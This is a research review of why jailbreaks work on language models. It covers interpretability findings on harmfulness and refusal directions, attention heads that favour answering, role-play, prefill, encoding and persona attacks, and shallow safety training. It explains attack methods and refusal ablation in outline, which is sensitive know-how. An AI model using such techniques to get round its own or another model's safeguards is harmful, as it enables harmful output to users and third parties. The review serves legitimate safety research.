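Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may be able to follow a request in an unusual encoding that its safety training never included. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests. The more capable GPT-4 could understand them, which made it vulnerable, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones.

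This resembles the fourth explanation, in which the model doesn't recognise the harm. But the model might also answer an encoded request because it hasn't learned to refuse requests in that form, even though it recognises the harm. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, so a model could represent a request as harmful without representing refusal.

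Neither of Wei and colleagues' categories involves an added drive to harm, and their tests on harmful requests could not have revealed one. The team had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and describes the support for its hypotheses as indirect. The categories are still used to sort attacks, for example in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). They are useful for describing how attackers construct prompts, but they don't establish what changes inside the model.

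### A toy model of drive and restraint

A small model with invented numbers shows why attack success rates cannot settle it either. Let the probability of a harmful output be

P(harm) = s(D − gH)

where D is the drive towards a harmful output on a given prompt and H is the strength of restraint. The gate, g, is 1 if the model treats the request as harmful and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is 0, approaches 1 as x rises and approaches 0 as x falls.

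Suppose D is 2 and H is 5 for the stop-sign question. The model treats the request as harmful, so g is 1 and the probability of a harmful answer is s(−3), or about 0.05. If a jailbreak lowers H to 1, the probability becomes s(1), or 0.73. If it leaves H at 5 and raises D to 6, the probability is also s(1). An evaluator who measures a success rate of 73% can't tell which change occurred.

A failure to recognise harm can produce the same 73% success rate. When g is 0, the probability is s(2), or 0.88, so a jailbreak that hid the harm in about 82% of requests and had no effect on the rest would reach that rate overall.

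A neutral prompt, such as a request for help with an apology, can distinguish some of these cases. The request doesn't call for a harmful answer, so let D be −4. The gate is 0, and the probability of harm is s(−4), or 0.02. Lowering H doesn't change this probability, because a gate of 0 removes H from the formula. Raising D by 4 increases it to s(0), or 0.50.

A stronger drive to help has a different effect from an added drive to harm. It raises D on the stop-sign question, where helping means giving a harmful answer, but not on the apology, where helping means writing a good one. The table gives the probability of harm in each case.

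| Change | Harmful request | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Restraint falls from 5 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Drive to harm adds 4 to D on both prompts | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Drive to help adds 4 to D on the harmful request only | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Model does not recognise the harm | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Testing on the neutral prompt can therefore reveal an added drive to harm, but it cannot distinguish the other three explanations. A negative result is also less informative than a positive one, because an evaluator could easily miss a small increase in harm. If D on the neutral prompt were −10, adding 4 would raise the probability of harm only to about 0.002.

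Process dissociation uses a similar comparison to separate impulses from control. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and adults tend to read the word instead. *The Self-Regulation of Automatic Associations and Behavioral Impulses* (Sherman, Gawronski and colleagues, 2008) points out that a child who can't read may score as well as an adult who overcomes the habit of reading. *Separating Multiple Processes in Implicit Social Cognition* (Conrey, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) extends process dissociation into a statistical model, the Quad model, to tell such cases apart.

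The Quad model estimates how likely a stimulus is to trigger an impulse, how likely the person is to detect the correct response, and how likely they are to overcome the impulse. It also allows for guessing. Overcoming an impulse affects the result only if the stimulus triggers one and the person detects that another response is correct. Detection plays the same role as the gate in the toy model. In the task with pictures of weapons and tools, people who expected others to observe their performance became worse at detecting the correct response but better at overcoming their bias, which suggests that recognition and restraint can change in opposite directions.

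*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) applied the Quad model to repeated tests of 2,036 people. The model's estimates of detection were fairly stable over time, but its estimates of automatic associations were not. The model can therefore separate processes that a single score combines, but some of its estimates for individuals are noisy or vary with circumstances.

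### Why the gate matters

The neutral-prompt test works because the gate switches restraint off when a request is harmless. Without the gate, the formula is s(D − H), and restraint acts on every prompt. The probability of harm on the neutral prompt then starts at s(−9), or about 0.0001. Lowering H by 4 or raising D by 4 increases it to s(−5), or about 0.007. The two changes are equivalent on every prompt, just as a stronger urge and a lower threshold are equivalent in a person.

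Ungated restraint could also hide an existing drive to harm. If D were 2 on the neutral prompt and H were 5, the probability of harm would be 0.05. An attack that lowered H to 1 would raise it to 0.73. An observer might conclude that the attack had created the drive, even though D had not changed.

Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, but only 9% when the reply was in plain text. They take this to suggest that what a model has already written in its reply influences whether it refuses. If so, restraint could take effect on a neutral prompt once the model starts to write something harmful. Researchers therefore need to know how weakening restraint alone affects replies to neutral prompts before they treat unprompted harm as evidence of an added drive.

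### Telling the explanations apart

Refusal ablation comes close to doing this. In the toy model, setting H to 0 raises the probability of harm to 0.88 on the stop-sign question and leaves it at 0.02 on the apology. If real models also stay harmless on neutral prompts after ablation, their restraint was not holding back a general drive to harm. Ablation also shows how strong the drive to answer already was. If D on the stop-sign question were −3 instead of 2, the probability of a harmful answer would be only 0.05 after removing restraint. Miller and colleagues' first test for a hidden urge uses the same logic.

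Researchers can also amplify a state such as hostility or desperation by steering a model towards it, then test whether the model begins to cause harm on neutral prompts. If harm rises only on harmful requests, the state may have weakened restraint or strengthened the drive to comply. Steering may both add harmful impulses and weaken restraint, as anger does in people, so it helps to measure unprompted harm and refusal in the same experiment.

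Helpful-only models are useful for comparison because they were never trained to refuse, so they have little restraint to lose. If a jailbroken model behaves like the helpful-only version of the same model, a loss of restraint is enough to explain the change. If it also volunteers harm that the helpful-only version does not, something else must have changed. Similarly, when further training on bad examples makes a helpful-only model cause unprompted harm, the loss of refusal is unlikely to be the reason.

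None of these behavioural tests reliably distinguishes weakened restraint from a failure to recognise harm, since both can lead a model to answer harmful requests while behaving normally on neutral ones. Recordings of the model's activations can help. If a jailbreak hides the harm, the signals for both harmfulness and refusal should be weak. If it weakens restraint directly, the harmfulness signal should remain while the refusal signal falls. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that some harm-related signals persist during successful attacks, which we would not expect if the model had completely failed to recognise the harm.

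A stronger drive to help or continue should leave both signals in place and increase the activity behind the answer. But the refusal signal may also fall, because the stronger drive has already overridden refusal by the layer where the signal is measured. Researchers therefore also need to change each signal and see whether the model's answer changes.

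## Do jailbroken models still recognise harm?

Researchers test whether a jailbroken model still recognises harm by comparing its activations on the same request with and without a jailbreak. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, the signal for harmfulness weakens during successful jailbreaks. In others, it persists while the signal for refusal weakens.

### A weaker harmfulness signal

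The first broad comparison suggested that jailbroken models fail to recognise harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released in 2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful questions on seven open chat models. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one in mostly the same words. For each model, they then subtracted the average activation on the harmless versions from the average on the harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction.

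In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this direction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, both older open models. But a bigger drop did not mean that a jailbreak worked better. One based on poems reduced the similarity more than almost any other, yet it worked on only 33% of the questions put to Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for the most effective jailbreak.

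Ball and colleagues then tested whether losing the signal helps cause the harmful answer. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it made to the activations, which they call a jailbreak vector, and subtracted that vector while the model ran. This made most jailbreaks fail, even when the vector came from a different type of jailbreak. In Vicuna 13B, 2% of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

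When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test on Vicuna, 48% of the attacks still worked. That is closer to the result for the random vector than for the full jailbreak vector, so in Vicuna much of what the jailbreaks changed was the harmfulness signal. In MPT 7B, removing the component made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that suppressing the harmfulness signal is a central mechanism, though not the only one, in nearly all the models.

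Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but a direction that partly represented refusal would also pass this check. Arditi and colleagues had already found that activations at the end of an instruction are closely tied to refusal, so Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole instruction. The drops in measured harmfulness became smaller in every model except MPT. Some of the apparent loss of harmfulness may therefore have been a loss of refusal.

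### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to measure a model's recognition of harm separately from its refusal. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's last word and mark the end of the user's turn. Deleting them made models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens. The team therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last formatting token.

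Even without a jailbreak, models sometimes answer harmful instructions and refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' hidden states in these cases. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions resembled each other whether or not the model went on to answer. At the last formatting token, they grouped by response instead, so harmful instructions that the model answered resembled harmless ones it answered, and harmless instructions that it refused resembled harmful ones it refused.

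The average differences at the two positions gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so this kind of steering could not show that the two directions do different things.

The reply-inversion test was designed to make them pull in opposite directions. The researchers take an instruction, such as making a cake, and append a question about whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Normally a harmful request leads to words of refusal, but here it should lead to a word of agreement. The researchers then steer the model and see whether its answer changes. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

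| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The most telling result came from adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request, which changed the model's answer to "Certainly". A direction that only produced refusal should have pushed the answer towards "No", so this is good evidence that the direction affects how the model classifies the request.

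The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgement stayed the same. But "No" is also a word of refusal, so the direction might have produced it regardless of the model's judgement. With the bomb, the refusal direction produced "No" even though that was wrong. A reader of the team's post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that saying "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by bringing out words that express refusal.

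On jailbreak prompts, the refusal score was generally negative, meaning that the activations were closer to those for requests the model answers. For some of these prompts, the harmfulness score remained high. The researchers also used the harmfulness signal to detect harmful prompts. Among those that the model Qwen2 had complied with, it correctly identified 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The activations evidently still contained information that could have led to a refusal.

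These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Ball and colleagues asked whether a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness signal, while Zhao and colleagues asked whether a jailbreak reverses it. Suppose harmless requests score −1 and plain harmful ones score 1. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score to 0.4 has weakened the signal considerably, but the score is still closer to that of a harmful request than a harmless one. The two teams also tested different attacks.

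### Different attacks suppress different signals

In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during three kinds of successful attack. DAN, which gives the model a persona that supposedly has no restrictions, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request until the target answers, suppressed the harmfulness signal instead. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both, and the activations looked much like those for harmless prompts.

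DAN therefore fits the pattern of weakened restraint, while CodeAttack and PAIR fit the pattern of unrecognised harm. However, the refusal signal was active on PAIR prompts even though the model answered them, so a strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt is apparently not enough to produce a refusal.

Chua and colleagues also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Under DAN and PAIR, both came back strongly once the model was writing its harmful answer, but under CodeAttack they recovered only partly. The team concludes that the model recognises the harmful content while producing it, but too late to change its answer. However, they built this second harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so a simpler possible explanation is that any harmful text activates it, whether or not the signal could have stopped the model.

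Their training method, also called HARC, tries to make the two signals rise together. Let p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and let m be a target level. On a harmful prompt, the training adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which disappears only when both signals have reached m. On a harmless prompt, the training penalises either signal for rising above zero. A similar penalty covers the opening of the reply. The model also practises writing refusals, and a further term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

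The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data did worse on both counts. After that training, the attacks still succeeded 15.7% of the time on average in Llama, and the model refused 23.9% of the harmless prompts.

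The comparison with ordinary refusal training suggests that strengthening the two signals contributed to the protection. The results for CodeAttack also suggest this: its success rate in Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, as one would expect if the attack leaves little signal to strengthen. An attacker with access to the weights could easily remove the protection by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

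### Role-play and the start of the reply

A role-play jailbreak can leave a harmful request explicit, so it is a good case for studying whether models recognise harm but still fail to refuse. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. They tested these on four open models with harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and collection, but the average refusal rate was only between 0% and 10.4% when the requests were placed in the wrappers.

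For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both into the same wrapper, with the same persona and scenario, so the difference in activations between the two should mainly reflect the harmful aim. They measured this difference first over the tokens of the request and then over the formatting tokens that open the model's reply.

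Let r be the average harmful-minus-harmless difference for plain requests, and d the same difference inside a wrapper. The score is

(d · r) / (r · r)

which is the projection of d onto r as a share of r's own length. A score of 1 means that the wrapped difference is as strong along r as the plain one, and 0 means that nothing is left in that direction. With two invented numbers per activation, let r be (3, 4), so that r · r is 25. If d is (2.4, 3.2), the score is 20/25, or 0.8. If d is (1, 0), it is 3/25, or 0.12.

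Chowdhury and colleagues use "harmfulness retention" for the score at the request and "refusal transfer" for the score at the start of the reply. In three of the four models, they could compare requests for which the wrapper overcame refusal with requests the model still refused. The scores below come from the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Requests | At the request | At the start of the reply |
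|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal overcome | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, still refused | not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, refusal overcome | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, still refused | not compared here | 0.35–0.40 |

Most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived at the request itself, but little remained where the reply began. This would happen if the model recognised the harm but the recognition no longer led to refusal. The team calls the pattern safety-relay attenuation, where the relay is the proposed link from recognising harm to refusing.

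Even when a model still refused, the wrapper had removed more than half of the difference in scores at the start of the reply. A weak score there makes a harmful answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Some groups of refused requests were tiny, with as few as one or two requests for a given model and wrapper.

To test whether the weakened difference matters, the researchers restored it. For wrapped harmful prompts, they added r − d, the average shortfall, to the activations at the start of the reply. With the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had previously got them to answer. When the researchers instead removed the component along r from the activations for plain harmful prompts, models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of them. The prompts did not change, so activations at the start of the reply must influence refusal. The size of the effect is less certain,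 because the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they had used to build them.

Chowdhury and colleagues next tested the parts of the wrappers separately and together. In three of the models, harmful compliance averaged 13.9% on plain requests. Adding only the persona raised it to 17.7%, only the scenario to 19.3%, and only the answer instructions to 26.4%. Adding all three raised it to 80.2%, a much larger increase than the three separate increases combined.

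They then used steering to try to undo one part at a time. With the persona left out, shifting the activations towards their average on prompts without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. But it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made the models more inclined to refuse in general, rather than repairing a specific link between harm and refusal.

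In Llama, the team traced some of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. Replacing their output with what they produce without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Further tests did not show where this information goes next, so "relay" is still a name for a pattern whose pathway nobody has identified.

A design flaw could have affected the main result. For Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts included a short system message (a general instruction that precedes the user's text), but the wrapped prompts did not. Gemma received no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

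A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing*, a 2026 study by Haiming Qin and others, in which role-playing models complied with harmful requests even when their reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. Qin and colleagues call this moral disengagement, Bandura's term for using a justification to set aside self-censure. A role or a fictional setting could serve as the justification. The written reasoning is evidence that the model had detected the risk. However, a sentence about danger may also be part of playing the role, and it may not reflect what determines the answer.

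### Attacks that begin after the request

Some attacks leave the request unchanged. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, usually a phrase agreeing to help, and lets the model continue. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four small open models. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%.

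Kwon trained a classifier to detect harmfulness from the activations at the end of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave requests that the models answered under attack average scores between 0.91 and 0.98, about the same as requests they normally refused. A monitor based on this signal flagged every harmful prompt under attack and no ordinary harmless prompts.

Kwon points out that this result is less impressive than it sounds. A language model processes text from left to right, so words added after the prompt cannot change the activations the prompt produced. The monitor was only distinguishing plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones. It was also tuned to the style of AdvBench, and differently worded harmful prompts from another collection averaged only 0.49. An attack that changes the prompt could also weaken the signal.

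The stronger evidence comes from a milder version of the attack, which got answers to 29 of 70 harmful requests. Requests with a weaker harmfulness signal were somewhat more likely to get an answer. The signal scored 0.63 to 0.72 at distinguishing answered from refused requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length and the number of alarming words did not distinguish them. Harmfulness seems to have had some influence on refusal, but the full-strength attack overwhelmed that influence.

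Kwon then added the harmfulness direction to the activations during the reply. In one setting, this restored refusal on 48% of attacked harmful requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size, but it also made the model refuse 12% of harmless prompts. In a second setting, the figures were 33% and 16%, with no refusals of harmless prompts. Kwon calls the direction a non-selective way to control refusal, though on these numbers the side effects were modest, and much smaller than those of the steering in the role-play experiments.

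Timing mattered more. Adding the direction over the first half of a short stretch at the start of the reply restored refusal in 42% of cases, while adding it over the second half did so in only 6%, even at double strength. A harmfulness signal that returns late in the reply may therefore have little effect, which supports Chua and colleagues' suggestion that recognition during generation comes too late.

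Another experiment suggests that prefill attacks mostly exploit a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text in the way it began, rather than disabling something that safety training put in place. When Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the prefilled words, the harmful continuation largely collapsed. The same thing happened in a base model with no safety training.

### What average activations cannot establish

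A difference between averages includes everything that separates the two sets of prompts. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and their harmless ones from a collection of general conversations. Those sets also differ in topic and style, so the resulting direction may partly track how the prompts are written. Matched pairs reduce this problem if they are written well. Chowdhury and colleagues later found that one of their supposedly harmless counterparts was still harmful and another was malformed, though leaving both out hardly changed the steering results.

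A single direction can also miss much of what a model represents. Ball and colleagues warn that harmfulness may take up several dimensions, so removing one could leave some of it behind. In the post about their work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues add that the harmfulness direction may vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. If a jailbreak shifts the representation of harm into a different direction, the score along the original direction will fall even though the model still represents the harm. In the role-play experiments, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk and turned away from its original direction at the start of the reply.

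In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions lie close together in the middle layers and separate only in the later ones. Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness in the middle layers of other models. If the two directions are also close together there, that is another reason to suspect that the harmfulness signal they measured contained some refusal.

Averages also don't show what happens on individual requests. A harmfulness retention score of 0.8 could mean that every request kept 80% of its signal, or that 80% of requests kept all of it and the rest lost it completely. In the second case, the model would have recognised the harm in most requests and missed it in the others. A defence against one of these failures might not work against the other.

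Steering experiments also need careful controls. When Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of an attacked reply with the average for harmful prompts, refusal returned in every case. Replacing it with the average for harmless prompts had the same effect. The first result therefore doesn't show that the harmfulness signal restores refusal, because any large disruption at that point was enough to break the attack.

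Even a clean measurement of a falling refusal signal would not rule out that a stronger drive to answer caused the fall. Ball and colleagues suggest that when a model still registers a request as harmful, the objective of following instructions may dominate and suppress the refusal. Neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction measures how strongly the model is inclined to answer, so they cannot show whether this happens.

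## Do jailbreaks also strengthen the push to answer?

To find out whether a stronger push to answer makes the refusal signal fall, researchers also need to measure that push. Several teams have looked for it in attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each head adds its output to the activation, so researchers can calculate how much the head raises or lowers the score of any possible next word.

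### "Sure" and "Sorry"

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models, all fairly small and now old. They trained classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless rewrites of them, then checked which words best matched the difference. In Llama-2-7B, these were "Sorry" for harmful requests and "Sure" for harmless ones. The team then gave each head a score:

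score = (contribution to "Sorry") − (contribution to "Sure")

The refusal head is the one that pushed hardest towards "Sorry" on harmful requests, and the affirmation head is the one that pushed hardest towards "Sure" on harmless requests. The team divided each head's score by its normal value, so a score of 1 means the affirmation head is as active as on a harmless request, or the refusal head is as active as on a harmful one. The table gives some of the results for Llama-2-7B.

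| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (adds a string found by automated search) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN (evolves a prompt by repeated variation) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Under GCG, the refusal head pushed towards "Sorry" as strongly as it did on a plain harmful request, but the affirmation head pushed towards "Sure" almost as strongly as it did on a harmless one. DeepInception changed both heads. Every attack raised the affirmation score in all five models, though AutoDAN raised it only very slightly in Llama-2-7B. He et al. conclude that every jailbreak also suppresses refusal, but their figures show exceptions, including GCG and PAIR in Llama-2-7B and two other attacks in Vicuna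 7B.

A simultaneous push towards answering could explain why Chua and colleagues found a strong refusal signal on PAIR prompts that models still answered, although the two teams used different models and measurements.

Affirmation and refusal are two ends of one scale here, measured in two different heads. GCG shows that the heads can change independently, so at least two parts of the model influence the outcome. But the score can't show whether a head raises "Sure" or lowers "Sorry", and the choice between the two words depends only on the difference between their total scores. If "Sorry" leads by 3, it is about 20 times as likely as "Sure" (e³ ≈ 20). Adding 5 to "Sure" or subtracting 5 from "Sorry" makes "Sure" about seven times as likely as "Sorry". In the same way, strengthening the urge to answer is equivalent to lowering the threshold for acting on it.

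On harmless requests, the affirmation head favoured words such as "Introduction" and "about", which might open an explanation. This suggests that the head promotes an answer and doesn't just hold back an apology.

The study has other limits. GCG searches for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, so increased activity in the head that promotes "Sure" is close to what the attack selects for. The team also measured the heads' activity but did not change it to see whether the answers changed. In *JailbreakScope*, a later version of the study, He, Wang and colleagues caution that a clear separation between harmful and harmless requests in the activations does not show that the model relies on that separation when refusing.

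### Heads that favour continuing

Deng and colleagues did change the heads, in a study of a jailbreak in which a phrase that invites the model to continue works much better in one part of the prompt than in another. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they swapped the outputs of individual heads between the two versions of the prompt and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Swapping most heads made little difference, but swapping a few in the middle and later layers had a large effect.

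The team then switched off the ten most influential heads one at a time during the attack. They classed a head as a safety head if more attacks succeeded without it, and as a continuation head if fewer did. The next table shows attack success rates in Llama on three collections of harmful requests when they changed three heads of one kind together.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
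|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26% | 58% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38% | 75% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20% | 44% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 25% | 58% |
| Safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16% | 16% |
| Continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63% | 92% |

Amplifying single heads in Qwen had effects in the same directions. These results are stronger evidence of two separate competing influences than the *JailbreakLens* scores are, because changing either influence changed the model's behaviour. But most of the successful attacks on Llama still worked without the three continuation heads, so much of the push to answer must come from elsewhere. Amplifying a head fivefold may also give it a larger effect than it has in an ordinary jailbreak.

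The safety heads also seem to have different functions in Llama and Qwen. Deng and colleagues used a version of the reply-inversion test in which the model has to say "Yes" if a request is harmful. Switching off safety heads in Llama reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help it recognise harm. In Qwen, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues think Qwen's safety heads control refusal, and that a strong enough urge to refuse interferes with a correct "Yes". In the toy model, Llama's safety heads would belong to the gate and Qwen's to the restraint.

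### Why the first words of a reply matter

A model continues from what it has already written, so a reply that begins by agreeing to help is likely to go on to answer the request, while an opening apology is likely to lead to a refusal.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that these openings strongly affect whether a model gives a harmful response. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, normally gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B's base version, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

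When Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models' replies with more and more of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models throughout harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, so safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins.

They suggest that the training data causes this. People who write example refusals almost never start with a harmful answer and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would come next.

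Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why most of the learning happens in the opening words when a model is trained to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.1, so the push is 0.9. Once the first few words have made the rest predictable, p might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05.

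Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, in both refusals and harmful answers, but only to about 0.5. At that level, the later tokens would still affect training considerably, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

Diffusion language models fill in a whole reply over repeated passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studied two such models and found that the region that matters most for safety was still in the first eight positions and the first eight passes. This concentration at the start may therefore be due as much to refusals that open with an apology as to the order in which a model writes.

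### How far safety training reaches

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models by starting their replies with harmful text of different lengths. With 25 tokens of this text, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

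The researchers then inserted the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's reply. Claude Sonnet 4 again refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text, so it could evidently still refuse. The inserted tokens probably interrupted the continuation and put the model back at the start of a reply, where training had made refusal strongest.

Training can also make restraint last longer. Qi and colleagues proposed training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 trained this way. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time.

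*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the same thing by how much training lowers the probability of each token in a harmful answer. For tokens 20 to 100, its baseline method lowered the log probability by 3.3 on average, while a new training method lowered it by 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made the typical token about 27 times less likely, and the new method made it about 8,000 times less likely. So even the baseline had some effect well beyond the opening words.

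An attack that supplies the start of an answer therefore adds a push to continue and also takes the model past the point where restraint is usually strongest.

### A push that works for harmless requests too

In these experiments, the push is towards answering or continuing, whatever the subject. The affirmation head is most active on ordinary harmless requests, which is how He and colleagues found it. Under GCG, it responds to a harmful request much as it would to a harmless one. Lyu and colleagues found that a base model becomes more confident as it continues either a refusal or a harmful answer.

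Two case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, show the same push working in opposite directions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's response to a prompt that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. The model wrote out the name without first connecting it to a harmful request. When features linked to that request became active, the model had already started to explain how to make the weapon and had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. It finished the sentence and then refused.

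Lindsey and colleagues describe a competition in one example between refusing and completing the explanation the model has already begun, with grammar and consistency favouring completion. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In Chen and Lindsey (2025, *Circuits Updates*), the user asked a harmless question about how to detect the weapon, but spelled its name in an unusual way. The model began to refuse, then finished the sentence by saying that it doesn't give advice about creating such weapons, which the user hadn't asked for. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence mentioned detection instead. Chen and Lindsey write that "grammatical coherence cuts both ways." They present the result as preliminary, but it is hard to explain as a push towards harm, because the pressure to continue made the model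 withhold safe advice.

A more direct test would amplify the push to answer on neutral prompts and check for harmful output that the prompt didn't ask for. Deng and colleagues amplified continuation heads but reported the effect on attack success only for harmful requests. Their defence, which strengthens the influence of safety heads and counteracts that of continuation heads, lowered Qwen's score on a test of ordinary instruction-following from 72.5 to 61.6. This drop would be expected if continuation heads also help with harmless tasks. But the same procedure with random heads lowered the score to 65.1, so much of the loss may be a side effect of the method.

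### Do jailbreaks activate hostile features?

The best evidence for an added drive to harm comes from jailbreaks that give the model a persona. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measures activity along an "evil" persona direction. Successful jailbreaks that matched this persona strongly activated the direction, while failed direct malicious requests left it near baseline.

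However, the models in this experiment had already been trained to behave in an evil way, either all the time or in response to a trigger. The jailbreaks may have brought out a character that this training had created, and an ordinary safety-trained model might not respond in the same way. Some of the extra activity could also come from the harmful text itself, because the researchers averaged activations over the replies, and a successful jailbreak produces a harmful reply while a failed request usually produces a refusal.

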